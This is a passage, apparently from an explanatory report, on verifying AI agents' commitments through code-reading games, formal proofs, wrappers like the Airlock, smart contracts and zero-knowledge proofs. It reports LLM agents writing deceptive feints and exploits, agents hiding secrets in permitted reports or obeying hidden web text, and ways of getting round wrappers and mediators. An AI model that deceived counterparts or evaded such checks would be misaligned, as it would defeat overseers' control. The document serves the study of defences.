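The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, according to GPT-4o, which judged the programs. They were also the only ones that often wrote feints, programs meant mainly to mislead. Yet they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and they relied heavily on defensive countermeasures.

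It is less clear that cooperation would last. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate evolution, plain payoff-maximisers took over the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one.

The programs themselves read their opponents' code mostly in the first meta-round. The models still adapted, since only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. So most of the checking happened between matches, on code the opponent could replace. A program that reads its opponent's code during the match doesn't have this weakness. The results also come from a single model with perfect access to code, and nobody formally verified the programs.

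Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had the same idea of using language models to read and write strategies as code. They started from the problem that one neural network's weights are hard to feed into another, because a network can have billions of weights and reordering its internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. In their method, o4-mini writes a program in response to the other agent's code, runs it, and revises it using error messages and scores.

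In three simple coordination games, the agents found the best joint outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together, some attempts came close to the best possible score, but the average score was unstable and fell in the later stages. The agents had the same interests in all these tasks, so neither had reason to deceive the other. The results show that models can coordinate by reading code, but not whether they could rely on a rival's code.

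In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies as short plain-language documents instead of code. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. A language model reads both players' documents and determines which choice that player's strategy requires. The top scorer, Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping everything.

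Writing strategies in plain language avoids CliqueBot's problem with an extra space, because a reader can recognise the same strategy in different words. But readers are somewhat inconsistent. Three models each judged all 81 pairings and agreed on 94% to 98% of them, differing only over borderline cases. The reader can also affect the outcome. When two Mirrors meet, their documents allow either sharing or taking, and the model happened to choose sharing.

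The language model also carries out each strategy, so no player can publish one document and follow another. A firm that published a cooperative policy for its agent would still have to show that the agent follows it.

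## Proving a property of a simplified model of the agent

A firm that wants to show that its agent follows a published policy has to establish what a program will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far anyone can automate this. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

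No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay out a certain $100. Suppose one could. Take any program P that can't touch the money, and write a new program that runs P and then pays out the $100. The new program pays exactly when P finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

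*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from this and similar theorems that universal verification of general-purpose AI safety is impossible. This holds for a verifier that must judge every program correctly, but a verifier of promises can refuse to deal with programs it can't judge. It can also require the prover to write its program so that the promised property is easy to prove, and to supply the proof.

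### Code that comes with a proof

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, turned this idea into a procedure for running a stranger's program safely:

1. The verifier publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The prover writes the program and marks facts that hold at certain points, such as each time a loop repeats.
3. A fixed algorithm turns the program and the policy into one formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
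4. The prover finds a proof and sends it with the program.
5. The verifier works out the formula again from the program it received, checks the proof and runs the program.

Suppose an agent has b dollars in its account, including $100 in escrow (money set aside to secure a deal), and promises not to spend the $100 before a deadline. Until then, its payment routine pays an amount a only if a ≤ b - 100. The verification condition is that if the balance is at least $100 before the routine runs, it is at least $100 afterwards. This holds because the routine either leaves the balance unchanged or reduces it to b - a, which is at least 100 whenever the payment passes the test.

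If the programmer had written a ≤ b instead, the formula would be false, since a balance of 150 and a payment of 100 would leave only 50. No sound system could then prove it. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent chose the payment, so a neural network of any size could choose it.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or even know who it is. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. The verifier does have to trust its own policy, the proof checker, and the algorithm that produces the formula. According to Necula, a simple version of the checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

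Finding the proof can be much harder than checking it, mainly because someone has to work out which facts hold in each loop. Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. The filters, written in hand-tuned machine code with proofs attached, ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language. But Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers could produce the proofs as they translated the code. The verifier also receives the whole program, so none of the code stays private from it.

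### Checking every state

Model checking needs less ingenuity. Someone describes the agent as a finite set of states with possible steps between them, and a tool visits every state the agent can reach. The tool either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it.

In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) applied model checking to agents written in MABLE, a language that resembles C but also gives each agent labelled lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. A compiler translates the agents into the input format of SPIN, an established model checker. In one test, written in about 250 lines of code, a manager offered a task to two bidders. Checking each claim took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor.

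One of these claims was meant to show that the task would eventually go ahead at a different price. But its formula requires only that the task's reward, which is 5, eventually be lower than a variable that the program sets to 65,535 before it compares any bids. The formula therefore comes true whatever the bidders offer. A model checker doesn't test whether a formula expresses the intended claim, so a verifier has to read the formula as carefully as the result.

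Six minutes is a long time to check 250 lines, and the time grows quickly as agents are added because their numbers of states multiply. Ten agents with ten states each have 10 billion joint states. Two agents that take ten steps each can also interleave those steps in 184,756 ways. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs add more states, so the MABLE compiler generates them only when a program needs them. A verifier that checks promises can often leave beliefs out.

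In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues (2008) extended a model checker for Java to handle agents written in several languages. In one test, a single agent had to pick up an object. The ordinary checker visited 11,080 states in about seven minutes, while the extended one visited 11 in four seconds. The extended checker was faster largely because it treats a full cycle of the agent's reasoning as one step.

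This shortcut can miss a breach. An agent that took the escrow money and put it back within one cycle would pass, because the checker would never examine the state in between. A verifier therefore needs a rule for which details a model can safely leave out.

### Reducing an agent to four states

An abstraction is a simplified model of a system that keeps only what bears on the property in question. It is sound if it meets three conditions:

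- The agent's starting state corresponds to a starting state of the model.
- Whenever the agent can step from state s to state s′, the model can step from the state that represents s to the one that represents s′.
- Every state in which the agent has broken its promise corresponds to a bad state of the model.

Every run of the agent then has a matching run of the model. If the model can't reach a bad state, neither can the agent. The model may also have steps that the agent never takes.

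Suppose the agent with the escrow tracks a balance of up to $10,000, the hour of the month, and 50 orders that each have one of four statuses. That makes about 10^37 states. The promise depends only on whether the deadline has passed and whether the balance has ever fallen below $100, which gives four states.

| State of the model | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Escrow intact, before the deadline (start) | The same; intact, after the deadline |
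| Escrow spent, before the deadline (bad) | The same; spent, after the deadline |
| Escrow intact, after the deadline | The same; spent, after the deadline |
| Escrow spent, after the deadline | The same |

Before the deadline, the payment routine always leaves at least 100, so no step leads from the starting state to the bad one. The model can reach every state except the bad one, so the promise holds whatever the agent decides to buy.

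Checking the table takes seconds, but showing that it accurately describes the program is most of the work. The prover has to show that no other part of the program can move money, which is much easier if every payment goes through one small routine.

### False alarms

Now suppose the designers split the payment routine in two. One part approves and queues a payment if a ≤ b - 100, and the other pays it later. The four-state model doesn't record what is in the queue, so it must include the case where a queued payment uses up the escrow. The checker therefore reports a possible breach.

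The next step is to replay the reported run on the real code. If the queue holds only one payment at a time and nothing else can lower the balance, the run is impossible and the alarm is false. Refining the model with the missing fact, "the queued payment leaves at least 100", removes the step to the bad state. The refined model has at most eight states.

If the queue can hold two payments, the alarm is real. With a balance of 150, two payments of 40 would each pass the test but together leave only 70.

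Tools can automate this cycle of checking, replaying and refining. Rice's theorem implies that the cycle never ends for some programs, and the verifier then has to treat the promise as unproven.

### Promises to act

A sound abstraction is well suited to promises that an agent will never do something, but it is not enough for promises that the agent will eventually do something. Suppose the agent promises to pay the seller the $100 after the deadline, and every run of the model ends in payment. The agent could still crash on the first day. The abstraction would still be sound, because the agent would have taken no step that the model lacks, but the seller would never get the money. Necula's main theorem has a similar limit, since it guarantees a correct result only if the program finishes.

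The prover therefore also has to show that the agent keeps going. A common method is to find a number that falls with every step and can't go below zero, such as the count of tasks left before payment. The proof also has to assume that the power stays on and the bank accepts the transfer. Setting a date for the payment makes a breach easier to define, because "Friday has passed and the seller hasn't been paid" is a bad state that the agent must never reach. But time passes even when the agent does nothing, so the prover still has to show that the agent acts in time.

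Even a promise never to act depends on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. If the agent gets the time from a server that its owner controls, the owner can make the deadline arrive early. The owner may also be able to log in to the bank and withdraw the money directly. The four-state model has no steps for either event, so a proof about the model doesn't cover them.

### Promises that depend on each other

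Suppose a buyer and a seller each have money in escrow, and each agent's promise depends on the other's. A verifier could build a single model of both, but two agents with 1,000 states each have up to a million joint states. With assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier checks each agent separately. If the buyer keeps its promise whatever the seller does, and the seller keeps its promise as long as the buyer does, both promises hold. The verifier examines about 2,000 states instead of a million. It can also check the seller against the buyer's stated promise, without seeing the buyer's code.

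The argument becomes circular if each agent's promise binds it only as long as the other agent keeps its own. Both agents could then spend their escrow at the same moment without breaking their promises, just as two players who each say "I will cooperate if you do" can both defect.

Timing can remove the circularity that arises when each agent's compliance depends on the other's. Suppose each agent leaves its escrow alone on any given day if the other did so on every earlier day. On the first day there are no earlier days, so both comply. Both therefore comply on the second day and, by the same reasoning, on every later day.

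This doesn't work for promises to act eventually. If the buyer will pay once the goods arrive and the seller will ship once the money arrives, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. One of them has to go first, or they can trade in small instalments so that neither risks much at a time. Two DupocBots, which move at the same time, avoid this deadlock through Löb's theorem instead.

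### How far the method reaches into neural networks

The escrow proof treats the agent's decisions as a black box. Proving a property of a neural network's outputs is harder, but the tools for it also use abstraction and refinement, computing bounds that are certain to contain the network's values.

Suppose a network has one input x between -1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, -x). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately puts the total between 0 and 2. The total never exceeds 1, because only one unit can be above zero at a time, but a tool using only these bounds could not prove that it stays below 1.5. If the tool splits the input range at 0 and treats each half separately, one unit is always zero in each half, and the upper bound falls to 1. A large network may need many such splits, and splitting on n units can produce 2^n cases.

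*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The table lists some of the networks and the properties that the tools tried to prove, but not how often they succeeded.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a set region |
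| Predictor for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The predicted remaining life stays within an expected range |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

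A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, since a question about one pixel can be easy to answer even for a large network. The vision transformers belong to the same family of designs as today's language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. These reduced models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

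The tools can also make mistakes. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. One tool, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound", so a verifier that needs soundness can't use them as proofs.

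Language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters. Another obstacle is that the properties in the table concern numerical inputs and outputs, and nobody has a comparable formula for "this message breaks our agreement". For an agent built on a language model, it is more realistic to verify the ordinary code that carries out its decisions.

When a network controls a machine, a second function can be trained as a certificate of its behaviour. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, offers this as an alternative to proving directly that a network keeps a power grid stable, which may not be feasible. One kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, works like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. If its value falls at every step, the system must settle. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it takes far less computation, so AI can search for it while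 a small trusted program checks it. Necula divides the work in the same way. AI agents can also write ordinary proofs, as they did for most of the theory of DupocBot.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying such proofs to an AI system together with its surroundings. The scheme has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

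The proposal could help rivals who don't trust each other, because each side could check the proof for itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, gives the example of proving that a group of computers used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model.

The scheme assumes a great deal about the world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many outcomes rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still.

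People are the hardest part to model accurately, but the verifier doesn't have to predict them. The model can include a set of things a person might do, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. A verifier could treat another agent the same way, as free to do anything within its power, without modelling its beliefs or goals. If the set is too broad, however, almost no promise will be provable.

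Errors in the model add up over time. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds for the real agent with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues more generally that the proposal moves the problem to whether the world model matches the world.

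Defenders reply that a model can be imprecise and still sound. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40. The system can also compare its observations with the model as it runs, and switch to a simpler backup if they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. These are good replies to the demand for a perfect model, but a proof inside the model can't show that the model covers everything that could happen in the world.

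A dispute about DNA synthesis shows the difficulty. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would mean simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. The defence proposes a far simpler test of whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. The test is meant to be cautious, and would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. But Dickson had already mentioned that someone could cause harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. The proposed test does not cover this, just as the four-state model does not cover an owner who logs in to the bank.

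Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to read those models. The dangerous AI's own model might be as opaque as the rest of it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour.

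The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the idea since 2024, but its emphasis has changed. It originally aimed, in part, to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann, who directs the programme, thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and the programme's first applications were in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects on proving production software and hardware secure, with goals that include containing AI agents. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of the world relevant to software is other code. A promise about money in a digital account has the same advantage over a promise to deliver a coat.

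A verifier also has to know that the proof is about the agent it is dealing with. Dickson points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system in the proof. According to the published defence, cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could link the system to the proof. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists this link among the programme's open challenges, along with producing proofs that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information.

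## Binding an agent with a small component that others can check

All the money went through the payment routine, so the escrow proof had to cover only that routine, not how the agent chose its purchases. The same approach works for many other promises. The builder of a large agent puts a small program, called a wrapper, between the agent and whatever the promise concerns, and the verifier checks the wrapper instead of the agent.

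### How a wrapper works

A wrapper handles each action in three steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying $40 to a named seller.
2. The wrapper compares the action with the commitment, using its own record of what has happened so far.
3. If the action fits the commitment, the wrapper carries it out and updates the record. If not, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.

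The result depends only on the proposed action and the record, even if the agent is trying to cheat.

For the escrow, the comparison is a single line of arithmetic. Other commitments need more reasoning, for example about fees that a hotel might add later. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, leave that reasoning to the agent. Their wrapper, the Airlock, applies Necula's division of work to single actions: the agent attaches a proof to each request, and the Airlock only has to check it. If C is the condition that the contract protects, the agent has to prove that

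C(s′) holds in every state s′ that could occur during the action.

This has to be true for every starting state that fits what the agent can see. The agent must also show that the Airlock's model of the action allows at least one outcome. Otherwise the statement would be true only because there were no cases to check, and the Airlock would approve an action for which its model gives no outcome. The Airlock writes out the statement itself, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

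In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits bookings to €2,000 including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The ratings come from an AI model and a prompt that both sides chose when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport, along with the agency's €300 fee in escrow.

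| The agency's agent asks to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel that pays the agency commission | Blocked | The hotel has no rating |
| Get that hotel rated, twice | Allowed | The rating is 5, and asking again returns the recorded 5 |
| Book another hotel for €900 | Allowed | The hotel's rating is 8, and €900 is within the budget |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Blocked | The address isn't the consulate's |
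| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Blocked | The job isn't finished |
| Collect the fee once the trip is booked and the visa granted | Allowed | The job is finished |

The Airlock did not detect the agency's conflict of interest or the trick in the email. It also paid the fee without first getting the family's approval, so the family couldn't withhold money the agency had earned.

The Airlock counts each booking against the budget before it requests any money from the payment provider. After the €900 booking, the next one can cost at most €1,100, even if the first hotel hasn't charged anything yet. Otherwise, two queued payments could each pass the test but together exceed the budget.

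### Correct and impossible to bypass

The verifier needs proof that the wrapper never passes an action that breaks the commitment, and proof that nothing can bypass the wrapper.

The first proof is manageable because the wrapper is small. Ciliberto and colleagues proved, with a version in Lean, that the contract's conditions hold at every moment whatever the agent requests. The result assumes that the Airlock's models cover everything its tools can do. The action that runs must also be the one the wrapper approved, because even a perfect check can't prevent a violation if someone can change the payee afterwards.

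The second proof depends on what else the agent can reach. Suppose the travel agent also has the password to the payment account and could use it to overspend at any moment. Even if the Airlock's designers modelled everything the agent might do with the password, no request would provably stay within the budget, and the Airlock would have to block them all. The Airlock therefore runs the agent in a sandbox that holds no passwords and has no network connection, except to the company that runs the agent's language model if the contract allows it. The same proof then covers any agent, so the family doesn't need a new proof when the agency upgrades the agent's language model.

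The owner of an isolated agent could still log in to the bank and withdraw the escrow. To prevent that, the wrapper has to hold the money or the only working credentials.

The wrapper also has to be placed where it can get the information it needs to enforce the rules. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tests a client's website for security flaws. The client allows up to 10,000 requests, which may only read pages and must stay on the client's domain. The wrapper blocks the agent if a page redirects it to another domain, or if hidden text on a page causes it to send its findings to a stranger. However, the wrapper has to inspect requests before they are encrypted to distinguish those that read pages from those that submit data. A monitor inside the operating system could identify a request's destination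 but not its type.

Even a well-placed wrapper checks only what its designers chose to describe. The guarantee from David and colleagues does not cover secrets that an agent hides in the wording of a report it is allowed to send. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then book a useless trip without breaking the contract.

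It is also unclear how much useful work an agent could do inside the Airlock. Prices and bookings can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof has to cover those changes, and it expires if the agent takes too long. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often agents would find proofs in time and what resources the search would use.

### Why blocking enforces "never" but not "eventually"

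A wrapper can enforce an agent's promise never to spend the escrow by blocking any action that would spend it. Blocking actions can't enforce a promise to pay eventually, because the agent breaks that promise by failing to act. There is also no point at which the wrapper could detect a violation, since the agent could still pay later however long it has waited. A wrapper that blocks every action would enforce all "never" promises, but it would also prevent the agent from keeping any promise to act.

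In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider identified exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to the summary in Basin (2012), every such policy is a safety property, meaning it requires that something bad never happens. The result applies to monitors that can only stop a program. David and colleagues note that monitors that can also edit a program's actions can enforce some other policies.

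A deadline makes the breach definite, but blocking can't prevent it, so the wrapper must also be able to act. The Airlock can do this because it holds the escrow and runs its own routine between the agent's requests. If the job isn't finished as the 30-day deadline approaches, that routine refunds the family without the agent's help. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that either the payment or the refund will start by the deadline, though the bank might still fail to complete it.

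A wrapper can therefore enforce a promise to act if it can perform the action itself. It can pay out money that it holds, but it can't make a coat or persuade a consulate to grant a visa. For promises like these, the parties can replace "I will deliver" with "I will deliver or you will get your money back", which a wrapper can enforce.

### A wrapper for the stag hunt

"I will cooperate if you do" is harder to enforce, because the wrapper needs information about what the other agent will do. Jan Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* deals with this by putting all the agents behind one wrapper. Each agent declares (or "attests") that it will cooperate or defect, and the wrapper turns the declarations into moves.

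Ondras's theorem concerns the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which beats 3 only if p is above three quarters. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag may both hunt hare because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt stag.

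Now suppose the wrapper sends both after the stag if both declare "stag", and otherwise sends both after hare.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoff without the wrapper | Payoff with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 3 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 |

With the wrapper, declaring "stag" yields 3 + p on average, which is never less than 3, so it weakly dominates declaring "hare". Both declaring "hare" is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, but both would prefer the equilibrium in which they each get 4. Ondras proved in Lean that this holds for every two-player game with the same ordering of payoffs, and for a class of games with more players.

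The wrapper helps even more in larger groups. Suppose ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, and each is 90% likely to take part. For any one hunter, the chance that the other nine all take part is only 39%. Hunting stag without the wrapper then yields about 1.5 on average, while declaring "stag" with it yields about 3.4.

The same rule would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the wrapper made both players cooperate only when both declared cooperation, a player who declared cooperation would get 2 or 0, and one who declared defection would always get 0. But a flaw in the wrapper would do far more damage than in the stag hunt. Once both had declared cooperation, a player who found a way round the wrapper could defect and get 3 instead of 2, whereas a stag hunter who did the same would get 3 instead of 4 and so would have no reason to try.

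The theorem assumes that the wrapper gets each agent's intention from a truthful source outside the proof, which Ondras calls a trusted oracle. Suppose the oracle reports that the other hunter will hunt stag, and such reports are true with probability r. Hunting stag then yields 4r on average, so r has to be above three quarters for stag to be the better choice. Without the wrapper, a hunter needed the same confidence in the other hunter, so the wrapper helps only if the oracle is easier to trust than the other hunter.

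*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which describes the same kind of result, reports that its only outside assumption is that the oracle is truthful. Apart from that, all 56 declarations in its code rest on Lean's standard axioms. Ondras gives one example of an oracle that satisfies this assumption and one that violates it, but only sketches how secure hardware or digital credentials could provide a truthful oracle in practice.

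### Smart contracts and escrow

Smart contracts put the wrapper on a blockchain, where many computers run the same program and no single party can easily change the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a smart contract can collect the penalty for defecting. Each player locks a deposit of more than 1 in the contract, enough to make cooperating the better choice, and the contract gives a defector's deposit to the other player. Neither player needs a court, because the contract already holds the money.

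The arrangement works best when all the information the contract depends on is on the blockchain. If two people want to trade digital tokens, the contract can take both tokens and then either swap them or return them. The blockchain doesn't record whether a coat arrived, so a contract for the sale of a coat would need a report from the courier, and the seller could bribe the courier.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how people and trading programs have exploited such devices, often for large sums. Many of the attacks involve the mediator, the party that receives everyone's commitments and puts them into effect. On a blockchain, this is whoever decides the order of transactions. Suppose a trader commits to buy a token at any price up to $105 while it costs $100. Because the commitment is credible, a mediator who sees the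 order can profit by buying the token first for $100 and selling it to the trader for $105.

An auctioneer can do something similar when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of $99, so the winner pays $99 instead of $60.

Participants can also bribe the mediator. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two drivers at a crossing obey a random signal. Each driver's average payoff is about 4.3, but a driver gets 7 when the signal lets them drive fast while the other stops. A driver would therefore gain by paying the mediator up to about 2.7 for that signal. The other driver couldn't prove bribery from a single crossing, because a fair signal could have given the same result.

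Some attacks work without tampering with the mediator. An agent can flood the network so that other agents' commitments never arrive, or send false information to the contract. A car's owner could cheat by altering the car so that it misreads "slow" as "fast", even though the car's program would still follow its rule exactly.

Penalties can also be too small to deter a breach. Sun and colleagues found that most deployed systems relied on detecting and punishing breaches, because cryptographic guarantees were still too expensive. But the gain from a breach can occasionally exceed any deposit. They cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

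The contract's code may have flaws too. In 2016, attackers used one to take about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's community then changed the blockchain's records to return the money. So a smart contract is binding only as long as the people who run the blockchain don't override it.

AI has made such flaws more dangerous. By 2026, AI agents had found and exploited flaws in financial smart contracts, according to research cited by David and colleagues. Anyone can read a public contract, so attackers can search it for flaws as easily as verifiers can. The best defence is probably to keep the contract short and prove its important properties before anyone puts money in it. A proof about the code can't guarantee what a deposit will be worth. The stablecoin TerraUSD, which was supposed to stay at one dollar, collapsed in 2022 without any bug in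 its code.

The Airlock can control things that a blockchain can't, such as a passport or a hotel booking. It runs on an ordinary host rather than on many computers at once, so both sides rely on attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to confirm which program is running.

### Nesov's adjudicators

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, has proposed that agents coordinate through an adjudicator, a small shared procedure whose results they agree in advance to follow. The adjudicator only has to compute an answer. Because it is small, each agent can know it perfectly while knowing little about the other agents, or even about itself. The adjudicator doesn't need detailed knowledge of the agents either.

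Suppose two firms have to divide a profit of $100. Each runs the same short program, which takes their published costs and returns a division. They get the same answer without negotiating or studying each other's plans. Nesov is mainly interested in agents that can't communicate but can still work out what the same procedure would output for each of them.

The agents have to commit to the shared procedure before they know its result. If each waits for the result and then decides whether to accept it, the procedure doesn't bind anyone. Nesov expects that committing early would also prevent commitment races, in which each agent rushes to bind itself before the other.

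A critic on the forum asked how anyone could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the procedure, instead of laughing at a partner who had wasted resources by following it. Agents that are in contact can inspect the program that each sends to act for it, but agents that can't communicate have no way to do this. The critic also considered a large agent that builds a small, understandable one and gives it some power, but thought it would be just as hard to decide whether to trust the small agent, because the large one built it.

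Nesov replied that the result of a small computation doesn't depend on who runs it or why: 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum. The large agent's reasons determine only whether the result has any influence. Nesov added that each agent only has to follow the procedure, and that the procedure itself should account for who else is likely to follow it, by covering the whole class of possible participants in advance instead of one particular partner. For instance, a procedure that takes effect only if enough agents join requires information about how many will join, but not about who they are.

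The point about arithmetic is correct but doesn't answer the critic, because a customer who knows that 23 + 17 is 40 still doesn't know whether the shopkeeper will charge 40. In *Proof of Collusion*, a commenter called Nisan raises the same difficulty about proofs, since an agent could build a cooperative program, prove things about it, and then ignore it. The remedy suggested there is to use secure hardware and audits to show that the program and the agent are the same.

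Whether considering a whole class of agents is enough depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, an agent told to "hunt stag" does better by following the procedure if more than three quarters of the class follow it, so an agent that expects this has a reason to follow too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to cooperate raises its payoff by 1 if it defects, however many others follow the procedure.

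There may be an exception if the agents' decisions are linked, as they might be if both reason in nearly the same way. Let x be the probability that the other agent follows the procedure if this one does, and y the probability if this one doesn't. Following yields 3x - 1 on average and defecting yields 3y, so following is better if x - y is above one third. Some decision theorists don't accept that such a link gives an agent a reason to cooperate when it can't affect the other's choice. Even if the link does give a reason, x and y depend on how the large agents reason, and an agent can't learn that from the procedure, even if it knows the procedure perfectly.

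Without an enforcement point, Nesov's reply therefore works only where agents already have a reason to follow the procedure if they expect others to. If the procedure controls the money, or every relevant action has to pass through it, the critic's question no longer matters because the large agent can't disobey. But then the adjudicator is a wrapper, and someone has to prove that nothing can bypass it.

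## Cryptographic proofs that keep an agent's internals secret

Most ways of checking an agent require its owner to reveal private information, usually its source code. A wrapper keeps the agent's own code private, but whoever runs the wrapper sees every action. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a prover could in principle keep its code, its data and even its rules private.

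### How a proof can reveal nothing

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985. Three properties define them:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept, however it cheats.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything it sees without the prover's help, so it learns only that the statement is true.

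The first two allow a tiny probability of error, so this kind of soundness is slightly weaker than that of a formal proof system.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The example uses a protocol by Claus Schnorr, with all arithmetic modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23). The prover has a secret number, x = 7, publishes y = 2⁷ = 13, and must show that it knows x.

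1. The prover picks a random number, w = 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = w + ex = 38, which it can shorten to 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a × yᵉ. Both come to 9, so it accepts.

A prover that could answer two different challenges for the same a could also calculate x, by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges. So a prover that doesn't know x can prepare for only one challenge. Here it will guess that challenge correctly one time in 11, but real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess has almost no chance of being right.

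A cheat prepares for that one challenge by picking e and z first and then working out which a makes the check succeed. The verifier could do the same alone, and the resulting numbers would look just like those from a real exchange. The verifier therefore can't learn anything about x from the numbers. They are convincing only to someone who knows that the prover sent a before learning e.

The prover can also do without a live verifier by computing e as a hash of a and the statement. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that nobody can predict without computing it, so the prover still can't choose a to suit e. Anyone can check the proof later.

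### Sealing a number

In cryptography, a commitment is a sealed value rather than a promise about conduct. The prover fixes a number now, keeps it hidden, and can't change it later. A Pedersen commitment to a number v is

C = vG + rH

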